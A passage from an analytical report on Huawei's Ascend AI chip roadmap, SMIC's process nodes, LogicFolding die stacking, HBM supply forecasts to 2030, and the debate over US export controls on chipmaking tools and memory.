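| 950DT | Late 2026 | N+3 | 2 | 96 or 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | N+3 | about 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | N+3 | 4, perhaps 8 | – | – |
| 970 | Late 2028 | probably N+4 | about 8 | – | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | 2029 | – | about 16 | – | – |
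| 990 | 2030 | – | – | – | – |

*Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit speed is double what was expected. If the expected speed was 4 petaflops, the 960PR will match the 4-bit speed planned for the 970 a year later. The 960 looks less impressive in 8-bit arithmetic. *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026) describes a linked system of 4,096 chips with a total of 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops), or about 2 petaflops per chip, a speed Nvidia's H100 reached in 2022.

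Since SMIC will make the 960 on the same process as the 950, Huawei probably needs larger dies or more of them to make the 960 twice as fast. Suppose the 960DT has four logic dies and eight memory stacks, twice as many as the 950DT. Assembly would then need 12 successful bonds instead of six. If each bond succeeds 98% of the time, 78% of packages would survive assembly instead of 89%, and each failure would waste twice as much silicon and memory.

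Releasing the 960DT early may not give China more computing power. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply cannot keep up. The 960DT also uses three times as much memory as the smaller version of the 950DT for only twice the arithmetic speed. The HBM that Epoch AI expects to go into 240,000 950DTs in 2026 would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs, which together would have two-thirds of the arithmetic speed and 80% of the memory bandwidth of those 950DTs.

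The 960 systems should waste less power on their network because Huawei will place the optical components right beside the chip packages. 董 reports Huawei's claim that 5,500 of these optical units replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kW, or about 134 W per chip in a system of 4,096 chips. But Huawei is comparing the new system with a hypothetical one that uses conventional modules, so power use may not fall by that much from today's systems.

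### What N+4 and N+5 would require

Ahmad and Wagner have worked out how SMIC could develop two denser processes without EUV. Their designs are hypothetical, but they show how much further SMIC could increase density. The density figures follow from the cell areas, as they do for N+3.

| | N+3 | Possible N+4 | Possible N+5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 53 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 198 nm | 170 nm |
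| Million transistors per mm² | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
| Similar density to | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 | Intel 18A's less dense cells |

For N+4, SMIC would fit four wires between a cell's power lines instead of five and place the two types of transistor closer together. The third wiring layer would need a pitch of about 35 nm, too fine for double patterning, so SMIC would have to use quadruple patterning (SAQP). The second layer would need SAQP too, unless SMIC removed some of that layer's wires. N+4 would therefore use SAQP for two or three wiring layers, compared with one in N+3.

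A rough calculation shows what this could do to yield. SAQP takes four more steps than double patterning, and finer lines also need more cut masks. If two layers switch to SAQP and each needs three more cut masks, with 13 process steps per mask, SMIC would have to add 86 steps. If each step leaves one chip-killing defect per ten wafers, the added steps would ruin 5% of otherwise good 400 mm² dies, but the higher density would still raise the number of working transistors per wafer by about 16%. With one defect per three wafers, the loss would be 15% and the gain only about 3%, which tighter overlay requirements could erase. SMIC would therefore benefit much more from a denser process if it first reduced defects in its existing steps.

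N+5 would move the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. That would free space on the front, where some wires could be further apart than in N+4. But SMIC would have to thin the wafer, align new patterns on the back with the transistors on the front, and add metal to the back. Ahmad and Wagner think N+5 could match the density of one version of Intel's 18A, though at a much higher cost.

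An EUV machine would remove much of this difficulty. Epoch AI expects that China probably won't succeed in building its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, which would keep SMIC at 5 nm-equivalent densities until at least the end of the decade. China has less need to make its own DUV scanners for now, because it already has hundreds of imported ones. The need would become urgent if Congress passed the servicing ban in the MATCH Act and the imported machines began to wear out.

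### How LogicFolding works

Huawei's long-term way around its lack of EUV is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Much of the delay and energy use in a modern processor core comes from its long wires. A longer wire has more resistance and holds more charge, so its delay rises roughly with the square of its length. Designers reduce the delay by adding buffers, small circuits that strengthen the signal, but these take up space and use power.

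LogicFolding splits each block of circuits between two dies and bonds the dies face to face. Hybrid bonding joins the dies' copper pads directly, without solder, and the pads are so close together that the bond acts like another layer of wiring. A signal can cross to the other die instead of travelling across the block. Halving the area of a square block shortens its sides, and the wires that cross it, by 29%.

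The first folded chip on sale is the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, which Huawei had released by September 2026. Bùi reports that Geekerwan's teardown found the major blocks span both dies. In the fastest processor core, most of the circuits that do calculations are on the upper die, and the caches that supply them with data are directly below. About 80,000 vertical connections run through the lower die, and the clearance around them takes up about 8% of its usable area.

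### Huawei's claims for the folded phone chip

Huawei says that folding raised transistor density by 54% (55% in some accounts), cut power by 41% and raised the top clock speed by 13%. Epoch AI points out that the last two gains come from different settings. For the 41% saving, Huawei ran the new chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 V and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 V, and said they performed equally. It measured the 13% gain in clock speed at the full 1.1 V, so a phone cannot have both gains at once.

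The lower voltage and clock speed explain nearly all of the 41% power saving. Switching power rises with the clock speed and the square of the voltage, so these settings alone would cut it by 39%. Folding may still account for much of the saving if it let the new chip do the same work at the lower settings. But the old chip would also have used less power at 2.5 GHz, and Huawei's comparison leaves that out. A fairer test would run both chips at the same clock speed, each at its lowest workable voltage.

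Huawei claims even larger savings of 58% for the graphics processor and 66% for the AI processor (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). Going from 1.1 V to 0.9 V cuts switching power by 33% at a fixed clock speed. If Huawei used the same voltages for these tests, the rest of the savings must come from slower clocks or better designs, so the 66% is a poor guide to what folding would save in an Ascend.

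Bùi calls Geekerwan's results impressive, but a phone test cannot show how many chips failed in the factory. Only the most expensive of the three main Mate 90 models has the folded chip. Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, reports that the other two have the Kirin 9030 and 9035. This may be a sign of limited supply, but it is weak evidence because phone makers often save their best chip for their most expensive model.

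Huawei is continuing with the technique in phones. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports planned clock speeds of 3.39 GHz in 2027 and 4.0 GHz in 2029. Tests of the 2027 chip have met expectations so far, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*.

### Why the density figures are not comparable with TSMC's

Huawei calculates density by counting the transistors on both dies but dividing by the area of only one. It aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre this way by 2031, which it presents as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. The transistors would still be 5 nm-class or 7 nm-class. They would use more power than real 1.4 nm transistors, and the chip would probably cost more and have a lower yield.

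Huawei's density figures are also higher than standard ones before any stacking. Huawei gives 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its unfolded 2025 chip, while Ahmad and Wagner get about 114 million for the same process with the Bohr metric. On that basis, they put the 2031 target at 295 million instead of 400 million. Both of Huawei's figures are about 36% higher than theirs.

Counting stacked dies this way raises other companies' densities too. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI chip, would have 460 million transistors per square millimetre, far more than Huawei plans for 2031. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic dies in its Feynman chips in 2028, which would raise their density above 500 million.

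### Folding a large AI chip

Folding saves area in the package but uses more silicon. If two stacked dies hold 54% more transistors than one die with the same footprint, a given design needs about 30% more silicon when folded. Some of that silicon can be made on an older process. Geekerwan concluded that the Kirin's lower die is made on N+2, which leaves more N+3 wafers for other chips.

Yield losses add to this cost. TechSoda quotes B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, as saying that Huawei chose to bond whole wafers together. The factory therefore cannot discard bad dies before bonding, so a good die often ends up attached to a bad one. The table applies the Poisson model at 0.26 defects per cm² to a phone chip and to one logic die of the Ascend 950, assuming no bonding failures.

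| | Unfolded yield | Folded yield | Change in good chips for the same silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 mm² phone design | 69% | 62% | –31% |
| 400 mm² Ascend design | 35% | 26% | –44% |

Folding would therefore make each Ascend chip better but reduce the number SMIC could supply, which would leave Huawei worse off overall as long as good dies are scarce.

The alternative is to cut up one wafer, test its dies and bond only the good ones to the other wafer. But a die that holds only half of each circuit is hard to test alone. Sources disagree about whether China can buy the bonding machines. Yang says the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control their export, while Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. Epoch AI notes that Besi, the leading maker, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half. That suggests Besi can sell at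 least some of its equipment there, but the figure covers all its products.

Heat is another problem. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip draws about 10 W, or 0.07 W per square millimetre for a 140 mm² chip. If the two logic dies in an Ascend 950 drew 400 W, they would produce 0.5 W per square millimetre. Stacking them to halve the area would double that figure, and heat from one die would have to pass through the other to reach the cooler.

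For these reasons, Epoch AI expects Huawei to practise on several generations of phone chips before it folds an Ascend in 2030. Huawei may move sooner. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that Wang said in September 2026 that the 970 and 980 would follow Huawei's "tau" principle. But Huawei uses the term for anything that reduces the time spent moving and processing data, including better networks and memory, so it may not mean folding.

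### Epoch AI's forecast to 2030

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It bases this on how long after an Nvidia chip's release an Ascend chip first matches it. On the road map Epoch used, the Ascend 970 comes close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 came out.

The 960's earlier release date makes part of this forecast look too pessimistic. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, the ratio of Rubin's 35 petaflops to the 950's 2 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic. From early 2027, the 960DT would reduce that ratio to about nine. If the 960PR reaches 8 petaflops that autumn, Huawei will be less than three years behind the B200 in this format. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 960 only matches the H100, so Huawei will still be more than four years behind.

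Epoch AI's forecast of total output depends much more on memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make chips equal to about one million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. The table splits the gap into how much more usable HBM Nvidia has and how much more computing it gets from each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM alone | 2026 | 2028 |
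|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing | almost 200 times | about 100 times |

Measured by total memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, Huawei's output would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

These numbers rest on several assumptions:

- CXMT increases the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.
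- Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028, down from 75% in 2026, as other Chinese designers compete for it.
- SMIC and the packaging companies can keep up with the memory supply.
- Most of Nvidia's 2028 output is the Rubin Ultra, whose specifications are still uncertain.

The 1% figure also excludes chips that do not need HBM, although the 950PR, which is probably one of them, makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in the road map that Huawei would use cheaper memory again. But Huawei has since split the 960 into DT and PR versions, as it did with the 950, so it may be planning another chip without HBM. A 960PR with twice the 950's 8-bit speed would count as about one H100. If Huawei could make a million of them in 2028, which would depend partly on SMIC's yield, its output would double to about 2% of Nvidia's.

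Under more favourable assumptions, the gap between Huawei and Nvidia is smaller but still large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would reach 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers. That memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and recent black-market prices are several times higher. Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which 18 times as many Chinese wafers go to HBM as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s in 2028, two years earlier.

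### Forecasts that disagree

Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about logic. They think SMIC will very likely beat the yields in their model as its processes mature, and is on track to make more than enough dies for a large domestic market. MERICS instead expects China to remain short of AI chips because all its designers depend on SMIC. Both forecasts date from 2025, and later reports of chip designers queuing for SMIC's wafers fit MERICS's better. Both are compatible with Epoch AI's forecast of a large gap with Nvidia, because Patel and colleagues also expected memory to limit Huawei.

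Some Chinese commentators expect China to catch up much faster. In *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, the telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang says Chinese chip technology has begun to reach world-class standards in most areas. He cites broad progress in tools, design, packaging and materials but does not forecast output. The economist Liu Gang says in the same article that advanced manufacturing still lags, and that a clever design "is not enough if manufacturing capacity cannot keep up".

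Huawei's accelerated schedule is stronger evidence for the optimists, because a company that promises a chip within about six months probably has working samples. The schedule shows that Huawei can design chips quickly, but not how many SMIC can make. Huawei's admission about supply suggests that manufacturing is harder than design.

### The case for tighter controls

Supporters of the export controls argue that they keep computing scarce in China and would work better with fewer gaps. The MATCH Act would extend the controls to more chipmaking machines and, in the Senate's version, to servicing.

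The comparison with TSMC supports the argument that export controls are holding back Chinese chipmaking. SMIC's N+3 reached the market five years after TSMC's N5 and is still less dense, even though its patterning is more difficult. Epoch AI concludes that the controls reduce the number of Huawei's chips through the lack of EUV and HBM, and make each chip slower because it is built on an older process. Huawei's move to slower memory in its highest-volume chip is hard to explain without the HBM controls.

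Supporters can also point to cases where weak controls helped China. Huawei obtained nearly three million dies from TSMC, Chinese companies bought 13 million stacks of HBM before the ban took full effect, and ASML kept selling scanners that can make 7 nm chips. Much of Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 depended on these purchases. There may be another gap, since Epoch AI lists the machines that bond wafers and the instruments that check their alignment as uncontrolled.

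Critics reply that comparing SMIC with TSMC exaggerates the effect of the controls. SMIC was behind before the controls began, and Intel struggled with a similar process even though it could buy any tool it wanted. New controls can also backfire before they take effect, because buyers stock up as soon as they expect them. As China learns to make a tool or part itself, banning foreign versions harms SMIC less and its former foreign suppliers more.

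### The case that controls help SMIC

Critics argue that the export controls gave SMIC the customers, money and practice it needed. Before 2020, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, according to Ahmad and Wagner. It was the only buyer of TSMC's first EUV process and one of the first two companies to use N5. When the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, China's best chip designer had to work with SMIC. A foundry learns from every wafer it makes, so SMIC gained from winning TSMC's most demanding Chinese customer.

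Huawei's account supports this argument. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said the controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain. Huawei and its partners also had to write their own chip-design software, and researchers at Peking University have built a prototype tool for LogicFolding. By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 large linked systems to more than 370 customers, according to AsiaOne.

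SMIC's processes are also spreading because the government told it to license them to Hua Hong. Ahmad and Wagner argue that controls aimed at SMIC become less effective once other factories know how to make the same chips. The government has a stronger reason to order this kind of sharing when it cannot rely on foreign chips.

Supporters of export controls have good replies to some of this evidence. According to 杨, the 1,000 systems were built with the 910C, a chip in which laboratories found TSMC dies, so the systems are partly a result of evasion. SMIC's record revenue came largely from older kinds of chips. Its factories are nearly full, so more demand gives it money to expand but few extra chips in the short term. SMIC also cannot use higher profits to buy an EUV machine, because nobody is allowed to sell it one.

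It is also unclear how many customers SMIC would lose if the United States relaxed its rules on finished chips. Washington has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, yet Nvidia expects no data-centre revenue from China. According to MERICS, Beijing is deliberately steering companies towards domestic chips, including through the electricity discounts. Critics can argue that the controls caused this policy, but Beijing may now continue it whatever Washington does.

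The two sides are partly arguing about different rules. Cutting Huawei off from TSMC and limiting Nvidia's sales increased demand for SMIC's chips, while restrictions on tools, parts and HBM reduced what China could supply. A government could therefore tighten the restrictions on tools, parts and HBM and relax those on foreign-made chips without contradicting itself. So far, the evidence that controls on tools and memory have reduced China's output is stronger than the evidence that extra demand has made up for it. The critics' argument is more convincing over the long term, because SMIC will keep the customers and skills it has gained even if the controls end.

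### What would separate the two views

SMIC's rate of improvement on N+3 would be the most useful evidence. Suppose 20% of the Ascend 950's dies worked at the end of 2025, in line with TrendForce's estimate for the process. If losses on a phone-sized die then fell by 4% a month, the slow end of the normal range, about 60% of the 950's dies would work by the end of 2027. If losses fell half as fast, the yield would be about 41%. A yield near 60% or above would suggest that SMIC can improve at a normal pace despite the controls. A much lower yield would suggest that missing tools and parts are holding it back.

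A slow pace could also come from inexperience, so a comparison between factories would be better. Hua Hong will use SMIC's recipes on different machines. If lines with mostly Chinese tools reach the same yield that older lines with foreign tools had at the same age, restricting foreign tools will have lost much of its effect. If they stay well behind, the controls are still working, and spreading the process to more factories will add fewer good chips than the number of wafers suggests.

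SMIC and Hua Hong are unlikely to publish these yields. Outsiders could partly estimate them from teardowns that show where the dies in later Ascend chips came from, shipment counts compared with wafer counts, and the share of chips sold with cores switched off. If Congress bans servicing, SMIC's output over the following year or two would show more directly how much it still depends on foreign suppliers.
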